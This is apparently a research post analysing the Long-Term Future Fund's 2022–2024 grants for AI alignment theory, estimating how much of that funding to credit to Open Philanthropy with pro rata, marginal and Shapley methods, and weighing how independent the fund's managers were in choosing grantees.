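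PIBBSS is a fellowship that brings researchers from fields such as biology, philosophy and economics into AI alignment, on the view that researchers can learn about artificial systems by studying intelligent behaviour in nature and society. Many of its fellows, but not all, do conceptual work. The same table includes $2,500 to Josiah Lopez-Wild for a computer, partly for a PIBBSS fellowship and partly for machine-learning code. Leaving out the fellowship lowers the wide total by $280,200.

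Starting the count a few months earlier would also noticeably raise theory's share, almost entirely because of the fellowship. The fund gave it another $305,000 in the previous reporting period, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2022). That was about a seventh of the $2.1 million the fund granted in the last months of 2021.

The largest borderline case is the SERI MATS programme, which received $316,000 in June 2022 to match junior researchers with experienced mentors for eight weeks. According to its summary, the programme aimed at "scaling the number of alignment theorists", which would qualify it as a theory-leaning fellowship. The grant is more than half the size of the narrow total.

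But the description seems too narrow. Caleb Parikh's write-up names seven mentors, including Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong, who are known for theory, and Beth Barnes, who is better known for testing what AI models can do. The fund later paid some participants to continue their projects, which were just as varied. MacDermott worked on agent foundations, while a team of four received $167,480 to extend an experimental method for finding out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true. The wide total above therefore leaves the programme out, though including half of it would be just as defensible.

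The summaries of five other grants mention theory but none of the listed subjects. The grants went to Magdalena Wache ($62,040, to find out whether theoretical research suited her), Nicky Pochinkov ($50,000), Tumas ($30,000), Jack Ryan ($25,000, to evaluate agendas in alignment theory) and Jonas Hallgren ($14,600, for a course on summarising theory papers). Such grants can be hard to classify. Pochinkov's summary, for example, calls the work theoretical but describes it as "trying to better understand how ML models work", which could easily involve experiments.

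The fund also paid for a retreat for the winners of a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. The contest asked for written proposals, so the retreat could arguably count as theory, but participants mainly met one another and professional researchers there.

| Choice | Change to the wide total | New total |
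|---|---|---|
| Leave out Turner's unpaid grant | −$220,000 | $1,255,936 |
| Leave out PIBBSS | −$280,200 | $1,195,736 |
| Add the contest winners' event | +$72,000 | $1,547,936 |
| Add the five "theory" summaries | +$181,640 | $1,657,576 |
| Add SERI MATS | +$316,000 | $1,791,936 |

The wide share is about 14% of the money recommended if SERI MATS is included, and 8% of the money paid out if Turner and PIBBSS are left out and nothing is added. The wide share therefore depends heavily on whether these three recipients are counted, while the narrow share hardly changes.

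### What the public records miss

Fifty-two grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Bergal and colleagues had announced in 2021 that public reports were now optional. If theory was as common among these grants as among the published ones, they would add roughly $80,000 to the narrow total. If all of them were for theory, the narrow share would be 16%, but nothing suggests anything close to that.

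The table seems to be missing other grants too. Its entries add up to about $10.0 million, or $9.8 million without two grants that the fund had not yet paid. Even with the $1.41 million of unreported grants added, the total is nearly $1 million and about 15 grants short of what the fund paid out. One of the missing grants may have gone to a theorist. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, wrote that the LTFF gave Turner $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley. The table has no such entry, though the fund may have approved the money in 2021 and counted it in the earlier report.

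The table leaves out some of the money, so theory's share of the listed grants is higher than its share of all payments. The share of listed grants is about 5.5% under the narrow rule and about 15% under the wide rule with Turner included. These percentages would be the better estimates if the missing grants resembled the listed ones.

About 70 of the listed grants, worth $2.1 million, went to anonymous recipients. The grant summaries are often clear enough to rule out theory. The largest grant, for $250,000, paid for a conference. Other summaries are too vague to classify, such as $80,000 for a year of full-time "alignment research" and $35,000 for eight months of research in AI safety. When a named grantee's summary is vague, their later publications may show what they worked on, but anonymous grants can't be checked this way.

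There is little reason to think that theorists asked for anonymity more often than other grantees. In the fund's next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), Linchuan Zhang wrote that he suspected some grantees asked for it simply because having a public funding source can be annoying. He thought this made it harder for the community to judge the fund's work, though at least one other fund manager disagreed.

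Some grants are hard to classify even when the grantee is named, because their summaries are vague. Garrett Baker received $96,000 in October 2022 "to work on alignment research", and neither rule includes that grant. In March 2024 the fund gave him $17,500 to apply singular learning theory to how values develop in AI systems, so some of the earlier money may also have supported theory. Grants to Thomas Woodside, Gergely Szucs and Stuart Armstrong are also described only as work on AI alignment. Together with Baker's, these come to about $250,000. If half of that money went to theory in the narrow sense, the narrow share would rise by one percentage point.

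Summaries can also mislead by being out of date, because they describe what an applicant planned to do and individual researchers often change direction. The fund granted Logan Smith $40,000 in September 2022 for shard theory. Zhang and his colleagues reported that the fund had supported Smith with $40,000 every six months for two years, and by 2023 he and his team had turned to sparse coding, which is experimental. The count includes his 2022 grant as theory because that is what the fund agreed to pay for, even if he had changed direction by the time the grant ended.

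Even the amounts are not always reliable. The event for the contest winners is $54,543 in Bergal's write-up but $72,000 in the table and the report's highlights. A grant for work on prediction market regulation is $71,000 in one place and $138,000 in another. The total at the top of the report is $12.6 million, which matches neither the $13.0 million recommended nor the $12.16 million paid. Differences of this size could move the narrow share by a few tenths of a percentage point, so it makes sense to round it to 5%.

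A grant approved in one period and paid in the next can also appear in both reports. Jeffrey Ladish's $98,000 to start Palisade Research, an organisation that demonstrates risks from AI, appears in the first report as approved but unpaid and in the fund's later list as paid in July 2023. Turner's $220,000 does not appear in the later list. The fund may never have paid it, or may have paid it without listing it. It is safer to leave his grant out of any total of money that reached theorists.

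### May 2023 to March 2024

Zhang and colleagues reported that in the next 11 months the fund paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants, out of $6.29 million recommended. They referred readers to EA Funds' searchable grants database instead of printing a full table. The database lists 1,591 grants made by the organisation's four funds between 2017 and 2025.

The public list for the period includes 11 grants dated April 2024, a month after the period ended. The official total seems to include them, because the listed, highlighted and 13 unreported grants together come to 140 grants worth about $5.44 million, close to the official figures. Excluding the April grants leaves only 129, worth about $4.94 million. The count below therefore includes them.

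Six grants meet the narrow rule:

- Wentworth received $200,000 in January 2024 for another year on natural abstractions, this time with a plan to build products and use them to test the theory.
- Cole Wyeth received $50,000 towards a doctorate on extensions of AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a perfectly general agent, to agents that can reason about themselves.
- Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas received $14,880 each for a completed study of Goodhart effects, described below.
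- Roman Leventov received $6,669 for work that included a review of how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals, seen through active inference, a theory of agency from neuroscience.
- Christopher Lakin received $5,000 for a workshop on boundaries, meaning the separation between an agent and the world around it.

Kwa and Thomas's subject is a good example of theory that bears directly on how companies train AI. A developer who can't measure how good an answer really is may rely on a score that equals its true quality plus some error. Choosing the answer with the highest score usually helps. But if very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality, the top scores belong almost entirely to answers with huge errors, and choosing more selectively eventually brings no gain in quality. Whether this happens depends on the shapes of the probability distributions of quality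 and error, and a mathematician can work that out without training a model.

The six grants total $291,429, or 5.4% of the money paid out. The wide rule adds six recipients. Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq each received about $32,000 to find a mathematical description of modularity. Zachary Furman ($40,000), Baker ($17,500) and Timaeus ($100,000, dated April 2024) worked on singular learning theory. PIBBSS received $103,822 through Epistea, which handled the money for it. These grants bring the wide total to $616,753, or 11.5%.

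Three grants are borderline here too. Samuel Brown received $82,298 to study how to avoid locking in today's values. Two anonymous researchers received $53,400 to formalise what it means for an AI system to disempower people, but they also planned to train and evaluate models with their definition. Pochinkov received $71,695 for work on modularity in language models, which seems mainly experimental. Adding these three would raise the wide share to 15%. Thirteen grantees asked for no public report. They received $529,819, about a tenth of the money, which is similar to the share in the earlier period.

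| Period | Paid out | Narrow rule | Wide rule, without Turner's unpaid grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | $550,234 (4.5%) | $1,255,936 (10.3%) |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.36 million | $291,429 (5.4%) | $616,753 (11.5%) |
| Both | $17.52 million | $841,663 (4.8%) | $1,872,689 (10.7%) |

The shares look steady, even though the fund's payouts fell from about $760,000 a month to about $490,000. Under the narrow rule, this is partly because Wentworth's renewal happened to fall in the second period. It made up more than two thirds of that period's narrow total, and without it theory's share would have been under 2%. Over both periods he received $380,000, or 45% of the money on the narrow list. Most of the other theorists on the list received a single grant of $30,000 or less.

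## How much of the theory funding to credit to Open Philanthropy

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF spent about $550,000 on theory by the narrow rule and $1.26 million by the wide one. How much of that to credit to Open Philanthropy depends on what the credit is meant to measure. An accountant would split every grant among the fund's donors in proportion to what they gave. Someone worried about losing a funder would want to know which grants would not have been made without Open Philanthropy's money. These two approaches can give very different figures for the same grants. Game theorists have a third method that combines elements of both.

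### Splitting every grant in proportion

Open Philanthropy supplied 40% to 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Its pro rata share of the theory grants is therefore $220,000 to $248,000 under the narrow rule and $502,000 to $565,000 under the wide rule. Counting the SERI MATS mentoring programme as theory would raise the share under the wide rule to between $629,000 and $707,000.

These sums apply a percentage for 2022 to a period that ran into 2023. The fund approved $233,000 of the narrow total in the first four months of 2023, and nobody published how much of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy in those months. For the 2022 grants alone, the narrow share is $127,000 to $143,000.

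Pro rata accounting is the right way to work out whose money paid for theory, because it never counts a dollar twice and doesn't require guessing what people would otherwise have done. But the pro rata share is the same whether the theory grants were the managers' favourites or barely got funded.

### Taking the money away

A donor's marginal share consists of the grants that the fund would not have made without that donor's money. Suppose a fund has $12 million, $5 million from Open Philanthropy and $7 million from everyone else, and spends $0.8 million on theory. Its managers rank the proposals and fund them in order until the money runs out. Without Open Philanthropy, they would stop after $7 million.

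Theory would lose all $0.8 million if its grants were all in the bottom $5 million of the ranking, and nothing if they were near the top. If they were spread evenly, it would lose five twelfths, or $0.33 million, which is also Open Philanthropy's pro rata share.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explained in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) that a lead evaluator scored each application from −5 to +5 and that other managers could add scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. It evened out its spending over a few months but generally didn't save from one year to the next, so a large loss of income would soon have raised the threshold.

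The marginal share is suited to judging what theory stood to lose if Open Philanthropy left. It doesn't work well for dividing credit among several donors, because their shares need not add up to the total. In the example, if theory ranked at the bottom, removing the other donors' $7 million would also eliminate every theory grant. Each side would get credit for the full $0.8 million, for a total of $1.6 million. If theory ranked at the top, either side could have paid for it alone, so neither would get any credit.

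*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives a historical example of the same problem. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. The world would still have had calculus if only one of them had invented it, so by the marginal method neither contributed anything.

### Averaging over the order of arrival

The Shapley value avoids this problem. Each donor's share is the amount it adds when the donors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. The shares always add up to the total, and donors in identical positions get equal credit, so Newton and Leibniz would each get half the credit for calculus.

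If the other donors are counted as one, there are only two orders in which the donors can give. If Open Philanthropy gives first, it gets credit for the theory its money could fund alone. If it gives second, it gets credit for the theory that the other donors' money had not already funded. Open Philanthropy's Shapley value is the average of these two amounts.

If theory ranks at the very top of the $12 million fund's priorities, Open Philanthropy adds all $0.8 million of theory funding if its money arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its average share is $0.4 million. If theory ranks at the very bottom, Open Philanthropy adds nothing by arriving first and all $0.8 million by arriving second, so the average is again $0.4 million. If theory is spread evenly through the ranking, Open Philanthropy adds $0.33 million in either order.

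| Where the $0.8 million of theory ranked | Pro rata share | Marginal share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the top $5 million | $0.33 million | $0 | $0.4 million |
| Between $5 million and $7 million from the top | $0.33 million | $0 | $0 |
| Within the bottom $5 million | $0.33 million | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Spread evenly | $0.33 million | $0.33 million | $0.33 million |

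The Shapley column shows zero because theory falls in the narrow range of grants that the other donors could fund alone but Open Philanthropy could not. If Open Philanthropy's $5 million is counted first, it runs out before the managers get to theory, and if it is counted second, the other donors' money has already covered theory.

The table treats everyone except Open Philanthropy as a single donor, which greatly affects the results. If two donors gave $3.5 million each instead, Open Philanthropy's credit for theory at the very top or bottom would fall from a half to a third, or $0.27 million. If the $7 million came from many small donors, that credit would fall to about $0.05 million, because Open Philanthropy would have to arrive almost first or almost last to affect those grants. Its credit for theory in the middle band would rise from nothing to about $0.57 million.

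Sempere found the same problem in a made-up vaccination campaign in India. A small charity that sent reminders got credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counted as one participant, but about 45,000 when it counted as ten agencies. The LTFF's other donors were somewhere between one participant and many, so a Shapley value for the real fund would depend partly on how the analyst grouped them.

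Shapley values are useful for sharing credit, or for planning when several donors have yet to decide. In an example from Sempere, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. If both consider only their marginal contributions, each counts 15 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they choose the joint project. Each donor's Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who used Shapley values would choose the separate projects and produce 20 units in total.

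But if Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get the money back, Alice does more good by joining him. Likewise, a donor deciding whether to give to a fund after others have committed their money should look at the marginal effect.

### Where theory ranked

The fund has published its score thresholds but not the scores of individual grants. The threshold was about 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, when the fund raised it to 2.9. According to Bergal and colleagues, the 2.5 threshold would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022, if the managers' scoring was consistent.

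Losing 40% to 45% of the fund's money would have required a deeper cut than that. In the summer of 2023, when money was very short, the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that had passed the existing threshold. Cutting 28% of the grants and then 40% of the remainder leaves 43% of them. If the cuts reduced dollars in the same proportion as grants, and the 2022 applications were similar to those of 2023, losing Open Philanthropy's money in 2022 would have raised the threshold to somewhere between 2.5 and 2.9.

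Theory's share of grants rose after the threshold went up from 2.0 to 2.5, which is rough evidence that theory grants had not clustered just above the old threshold. Of the grants listed in the fund's report, 4 of about 160 from January to October 2022 meet the narrow rule, compared with 11 of about 100 from November 2022 to April 2023. By value, theory's share under that rule rose from 4% to about 9%. Under the wide rule, it rose from 12% to 16%, even without Alexander Turner's unpaid grant.

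The mix of applications may also have changed, since the fund received 90 a month in early 2023, up from 69 a month in 2022. Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000 made up more than a third of the later theory money. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the fund gave to theorists only when it had money to spare.

The following year was worse for the less established theorists. Narrow theory grants to people other than John Wentworth fell by nearly two thirds, from about $23,000 a month in the 16 months to April 2023 to about $8,000 a month in the next 11, while the fund's total payouts fell by a little over a third. This suggests that the smaller theory grants were closer to the fund's cutoff than the average grant, though the later figure is based on only five grants.

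Wentworth's own funding looks safer. The fund renewed his support in January 2024, when, according to Zhang and colleagues, its bar for grants was below its September 2023 peak but still higher than for most of 2022. The renewal makes it likely that his $180,000 grant from 2022 would have survived a large cut, though it doesn't prove this, because his plans had changed by then.

#### The fund's examples of marginal grants

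The fund also published 20 made-up examples of applications it would support with six-month budgets ranging from $100,000 to $10 million. Caleb Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and grouped them by the budget the fund would need to reach them. Parikh and Linchuan Zhang then picked applications at random from each group, and Zhang blended them into fictional ones.

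Only one of them, an $85,000 grant for a computer science graduate to move into agent foundations, is clearly alignment theory. The fund would have made this grant only with a budget of about $7.5 million, which corresponds to the old threshold of 2.0. A similar applicant could therefore have got funding during most of 2022 but not afterwards.

This is weak evidence that the managers thought little of theory, because the fictional applicant had already received money to learn about machine learning safety and had little to show for it, which would hurt an application in any subject. One example in 20 is also about what to expect if theory made up 5% of the applications. In another example, which the fund would support even with only $100,000, the applicant is a highly recommended graduate in theoretical computer science, though the proposed work is on the failures of existing AI models.

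In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund followed up with *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected*, a list of ten fictional proposals based on real ones. Two lean towards theory: $100,000 for a doctoral student to work partly on singular learning theory, and $130,000 for a year's research that includes formal ideas about corrigibility. Together they make up $230,000 of the $467,000 on the list, so extra money might then have helped theory more than proportionally.

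These proposals wouldn't have been marginal in 2022, when the bar was much lower. They would probably have passed easily, and would have become marginal only if the fund had lost a large part of its income. A later list of nine borderline proposals from the Long-Term Future Fund contains no agent foundations work. The closest is a test of how far language models pursue goals, which is experimental. With so few examples, one or two proposals can change the conclusion.

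#### What a large cut would probably have done

Theorists had some protection because they worked on alignment. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a question session that Zhang hosted, a fund manager said that when money ran short in 2023, the managers decided to put nearly all of it into alignment grants, and nobody at the fund objected. If they had done the same in 2022, much of the cut would have fallen on biosecurity, forecasting and community projects. This would have helped alignment experimenters as much as theorists.

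Even the fund's private scores could not show exactly which grants it would still have made without Open Philanthropy's money. Managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would pass, so they scored carefully only near the threshold. A grant that was clearly good enough might get a 3 or a 4 without much thought, but with nearly half its money gone, the fund would have had to choose among these grants.

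The evidence is consistent with theory grants ranking somewhat high or somewhat low, but either extreme looks unlikely. An even spread through the ranking is a reasonable starting point, and gives a marginal share of $220,000 to $248,000 under the narrow rule. If Wentworth's grant would have been made without Open Philanthropy's money and the others were spread evenly, the share falls to between $148,000 and $167,000.

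The loss to theorists could have been smaller. Linch thought there was a fairly high probability that any particular grant among the fund's highlights would otherwise have been funded in some form. The fund also fairly regularly offered applicants less than they had asked for, so with less money it might have given some theorists smaller grants instead of none. Kosoy already had a second funder, MIRI.

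### When one donor's gift changes another's

In practice, donors adjust their gifts in response to one another, though so far we have treated each gift as a fixed amount. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors who would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to give, it makes sense to save the money for something else. In notes on donor coordination, Open Philanthropy (2016) warned that if Good Ventures, a large funder, simply filled whatever gaps individuals left, those individuals would have less reason to give to the best charities.

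EA Funds acknowledged that this could have happened to its own donors. Linch wrote that under the old system of fixed grants, an extra dollar raised from the public could have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less and spend that dollar on its other projects.

Suppose Open Philanthropy wants the fund's total to stay at exactly $12 million. Another donor, who admires the fund's theorists, gives an extra $1 million, and Open Philanthropy cuts its own gift from $5 million to $4 million. The fund makes the same grants as before, including $0.8 million for theory. The new donor's $1 million in effect pays for whatever Open Philanthropy does with the money it saved, which could well be experiments.

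Open Philanthropy's pro rata credit for theory falls from $0.33 million to $0.27 million, even though its effect on theory is no smaller. If it would have paid the full $12 million by itself, its Shapley value should be higher than the earlier table shows. With theory spread evenly and other donors giving $7 million, its Shapley value would be $0.57 million instead of $0.33 million, because Open Philanthropy could have supported every theory grant alone.

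Linch wrote only that this could happen, and no published record shows that it did. Open Philanthropy set the size of its February 2022 award two years ahead, so a surge in public donations could have affected only later awards. In 2023, EA Funds replaced the fixed grants with a matching offer, under which public donations increased Open Philanthropy's contribution instead of reducing it.

A large funder can also avoid the problem by "splitting", or promising to cover a fixed percentage of a charity's funding gap whatever others do. A small donor's dollar then adds a full dollar that year. But some displacement can return if gaps carry over, as the title of *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) indicates. If the large funder always covers half, a dollar given this year leaves next year's gap a dollar smaller, so the large funder pays 50 cents less next year.

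Displacement may also have worked in the opposite direction, with other donors giving less to the LTFF because they knew Open Philanthropy was supporting it. If they would have replaced $2 million of Open Philanthropy's $5 million, the fund would have had $9 million without Open Philanthropy. With the cut spread evenly across the fund's grants, theory would then have lost $0.2 million instead of $0.33 million.

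Sempere applies the Shapley value to a similar case. A charity spends $1 million on malaria nets, but a government aid agency would have spent $500,000 on nets if the charity had not. The agency instead puts its money into something half as useful. The charity's credit is $875,000, less than it spent, because it pushed the agency's money towards a worse use.

It is less likely that Open Philanthropy would have supported the same theorists directly if it had given nothing to the fund. In the 2023 question session, one of its grant-makers, writing in a personal capacity, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had no open call for research on AI safety itself at the time, though it found some researchers in other ways.

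Open Philanthropy's direct grants may also have helped theorists by leaving more of the LTFF's money for people working alone, as most of the theorists on the narrow list did. A fund manager recalled that Open Philanthropy didn't want to fund an organisation directly and then fund it again through the LTFF. The LTFF therefore spent less time evaluating organisations that Open Philanthropy already backed, but it did not do the same for individuals. The shares calculated above don't include this effect.

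## Who chose the theory grants

Each theory grant that Open Philanthropy helped pay for began as an application to the LTFF, and the fund's own managers decided on it. But the fund's chair also worked for Open Philanthropy throughout the period from January 2022 to April 2023, when the fund made all fifteen grants on the first narrow list. How much this matters depends on what the chair did and who else took part in the decisions.

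### From application to grant

From 2021, people could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at any time. The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, who scored it first, often after interviewing the applicant or writing to referees. The fund then averaged that score with the others.

Often few fund managers scored a given application. In Zhang's question session of September 2023, one manager wrote that for the vast majority of applications, one person did the evaluation and the chair then checked the decision. Another wrote that two or three people usually scored an application, with more for large or borderline grants. These accounts are consistent if the chair was usually the second scorer.

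When managers disagreed, they could vote. Zhang and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people interested in AI safety. The lead evaluator strongly supported the grant, and it passed even though two managers who examined it in detail were not convinced that it met the bar. The fund generally leaned towards making a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because it thought proposals with a passionate supporter were more likely to become big successes than proposals everyone mildly liked.

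This policy probably helped theorists, since an unusual research programme may appeal to only one fund manager. If one manager gives a proposal 5 and two others give it 1 each, the average is 2.3. That was enough for most of 2022, but not after the threshold rose to 2.5 that November. A higher threshold therefore gives a single enthusiastic manager less influence, even if nobody's opinion of theory changes.

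The lead evaluator also proposed how much to pay. According to Bergal and colleagues, managers commonly started from about 70% of what the applicant could earn for similar work in industry. The chair and Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, then reviewed the amount. The chair assigned the applications, usually gave the second opinion and had a say in the amount, so a chair who disliked theory could have blocked much of the theory funding.

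### Evidence that the fund was free

Open Philanthropy attached few restrictions to its grants, saw little of the fund's work as an organisation, and employed few of the people who decided what the fund would support. In the summer of 2023 the fund had four permanent managers and five guest managers, and EA Funds identified only one of the nine, Asya Bergal, as an Open Philanthropy employee. Among the others, Oliver Habryka ran the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment theory first appears, and Linchuan Zhang was a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank.

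Most managers worked on the fund three to ten hours a week and earned their living elsewhere. This gave them only partial independence from Open Philanthropy, because in a field with one dominant funder an outside employer may well depend on the same money. Some managers still spoke freely, including one who wrote in the question session of "many disagreements with the funding decisions of Open Philanthropy".

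Another manager wrote there that Open Philanthropy's evaluations did not greatly influence the manager's own, with some exceptions. The manager spent less time checking whether a project could damage anyone's reputation if Open Philanthropy had already funded it. The manager might also ask Open Philanthropy about technical fields it knew well, such as biosecurity.

Few of the LTFF's stronger applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, so the fund's managers often had no Open Philanthropy evaluation to consult when assessing theorists. For a mathematician who worked alone, they would usually have had to form an opinion without Open Philanthropy's help.

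Although the LTFF's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy, the two organisations were less close than one might expect. One manager had the impression that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating the good applications that the LTFF could not afford to fund.

### Evidence of influence

Bergal became a fund manager in June 2020 and chair in February 2021, and joined Open Philanthropy that April. EA Funds reported a similar sequence at the EAIF, where Max Daniel became chair in mid-2021 and joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. So Open Philanthropy hired people who were already running the two funds, rather than installing its own staff there. The effect on the funds' independence may have been much the same, because Open Philanthropy then paid both chairs for their main jobs, where Claire Zabel supervised them. The overlap ended only as part of the 2023 changes.

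Zabel was also on the board of the British charity that housed EA Funds. She met Parikh regularly, heard how the funds were doing, and advised him on long-term strategy and day-to-day matters. Zabel, an Open Philanthropy official, thus advised Parikh and also supervised Bergal, the two people who reviewed the size of the LTFF's grants.

At least once, Zabel herself helped allocate the fund's money. In November 2020 the organiser of a fellowship for new founders asked the LTFF to set aside up to $200,000 for the fellows' projects. According to EA Funds' May 2021 list of grants, a committee of four, including Zabel as Open Philanthropy's representative, chose the winners. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, kept a veto over the LTFF's portion. Bergal wrote that she was comfortable with this because she trusted the committee's collective judgement.

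By then, only one project's founder had accepted a grant. The project studied practical ways to keep people safe and productive, such as better air quality. It had nothing to do with theory, and Open Philanthropy had not yet begun funding the LTFF's grants. But the episode shows how readily the fund let trusted outsiders, including people at Open Philanthropy, make a choice for it.

Some pressure to follow Open Philanthropy came from the fund managers who wanted to give its views more weight. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, attributes such deference to a lack of time. She says managers relied on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants, and were "more likely to lean on OP's evaluation of the person or org". Kagan was discussing ambitious new organisations, which take especially long to assess, whereas most of the theorists were individuals asking for modest stipends.

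In 2021 and 2022 the fund also tried to use the same bar as other funders concerned with the long-term future, and one manager recalled that in practice this meant matching Open Philanthropy's. That could have changed how many theory grants the fund approved, but it would have had less effect on which ones, since two funders can set the same bar and still disagree about who meets it.

EA Funds hoped that more distance from Open Philanthropy would let it "pursue activities that Open Philanthropy thinks are less promising" than its existing work. This suggests that it had held back from some such activities, but it gave no examples and may have been thinking more of new programmes than of individual grants.

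### Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000

Only two of the fifteen narrow theory grants came with a published write-up by a named evaluator. Matthew Gray wrote about Daniel Kokotajlo's $10,000 grant for a retreat, and Habryka wrote about Kosoy's grant, which MIRI matched. Bergal and colleagues named no evaluator for John Wentworth's $180,000 grant, the largest on the list.

Habryka had engaged relatively little with Kosoy's central research agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied mainly on positive references. He had also read her comments in other online discussions and thought they showed a deep understanding of the alignment problem. His best guess was that her work would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, which would help other researchers choose between approaches. But he warned that he was deferring to other people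 so heavily that he did not particularly trust his own predictions.

Habryka had reasoned the same way when the fund gave Kosoy an earlier $100,000. In the fund's *November 2020* (2020), a report on that autumn's grants, he wrote that the references came from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers. Not all of them considered her agenda the most promising in the field, but almost all thought it worth pursuing. Habryka did know some of her other work, and this grant excited him most in that round.

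The earlier grant is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not pick Kosoy. When the fund made it, Bergal was an ordinary manager who did not yet work at Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy did not make its first award that could pay for the LTFF's grants until more than a year later. The 2023 grant continued support that the fund had first chosen to give with other donors' money.

Habryka could not judge Kosoy's mathematics himself and relied on referees, which also complicates the idea that Open Philanthropy might have used the LTFF to cover a field its own staff could not judge. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the fund had formal authority over the grant, but the researchers who vouched for her had much of the real authority. The fund could offer a larger donor a sense of whom to ask and a willingness to act on the answer.

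Wentworth's $35,000 grant of 2021 was decided in a similar way, although his evaluator knew the subject. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who worked at MIRI, found the research very exciting. He added that he would have backed Wentworth even if he hadn't, because researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" that lets them follow their own ideas. He also cited the support of two MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Four of the fund's six managers gave the proposal the highest possible score. MIRI's staff therefore had a visible part in choosing both theorists. Habryka did not name his referees in 2023, so Open Philanthropy's staff could have been among them, but nothing he wrote suggests it.

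### Alexander Turner's $220,000

Habryka understood Turner's research but doubted it. The fund had supported Turner since April 2019, when it gave him $30,000 towards a thesis on mild optimisation (getting a system to pursue its goal less forcefully) and corrigibility. Turner was then working on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka thought this work very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems of alignment. He probably would have recommended a smaller grant, or none, if other researchers whose judgement he trusted had not been excited about it.

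By 2020 Turner's results had made Habryka more open to the approach. In 2023 he still disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research and was not very excited about shard theory. But he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years.

Habryka argued that Turner had done high-quality work in directions that Habryka expected to be fruitless, and had found more there than Habryka expected. He reasoned that it is more important to encourage a researcher who shows a funder to be partly wrong about a direction than one whose results the funder could have predicted. He also liked Turner's newer experiments on steering language models, which he called an obvious thing to try. The $220,000 was partly for interpretability, so his support did not rest on theory alone.

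In the question session, one fund manager wrote that the fund sometimes considered projects in which no manager saw world-saving potential, but whose applicants had done useful work before or had good endorsements. Some managers gave such evidence much more weight than others, so a theorist's chances could depend on who received the application.

Grant decisions could also depend on what the fund manager thought of independent work. At a question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), Adam Gleave wrote that he thought it was hard for people to do great work independently, and that he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Other managers worried more about the incentives inside organisations, especially universities. Four months before she joined Open Philanthropy, Bergal wrote that she was excited about funding independent work.

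Habryka's support for Turner is evidence that Open Philanthropy did not closely control the grants, because a manager who sets aside his own opinion of a research direction has little reason to adopt a donor's instead. The evidence would be stronger if Open Philanthropy had disliked the proposal, but Habryka mentioned no assessment by Open Philanthropy of either Turner or Kosoy. Open Philanthropy might have been happy to make both grants itself.

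### What Bergal knew and what she controlled

Bergal knew about the theory grants. She was the first author of the report that listed them, and as chair she would normally have reviewed a grant as large as Turner's. When she announced in 2023 that she was stepping down, she named seven grantees that stood out to her, including Kosoy but not Wentworth or Turner. The others included a prediction market, a podcast and a forecasting tournament.

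She kept her two roles formally apart. In the fund's reports, she wrote that her views were personal and that a grant from the LTFF did not mean an applicant was more likely to get money from Open Philanthropy. She put a similar disclaimer on her forum profile, under the name abergal, where she also wrote that she spent half her time on AI and half on building the effective altruism community. She volunteered for the fund.

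Her praise for Kosoy is therefore not a statement of Open Philanthropy's policy. But Open Philanthropy did have some involvement in her work for the fund, since it had agreed with her on how much time she would give it. She also wrote that reading the fund's applications had helped her see what Open Philanthropy might support, and that her experience there had led her to push her team to investigate certain areas sooner. She did not say whether any of what she learned concerned theory.

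Open Philanthropy could have learned about the theory grants without her. By February 2022, when it awarded the two funds $7.8 million, the LTFF had published detailed reasons for its grants to Kosoy, Wentworth and Turner. It had described Kosoy's project as "creating a mathematical theory of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Anyone who looked through the fund's record before recommending the award would have seen that it backed theorists. Open Philanthropy as an organisation is much less likely to have known about each later grant before the fund made it.

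It is harder to tell whether Bergal influenced the choice of theorists. Most of her write-ups were on other subjects. In her July 2021 report with colleagues, she covered forecasting, AI governance and a book on the history of concern for the long-term future, while Hubinger and Gleave wrote about the technical alignment grants. However, she was the original evaluator of the SERI MATS mentoring programme, which trained some theorists, and she handled the retreat for winners of the contest on eliciting latent knowledge.

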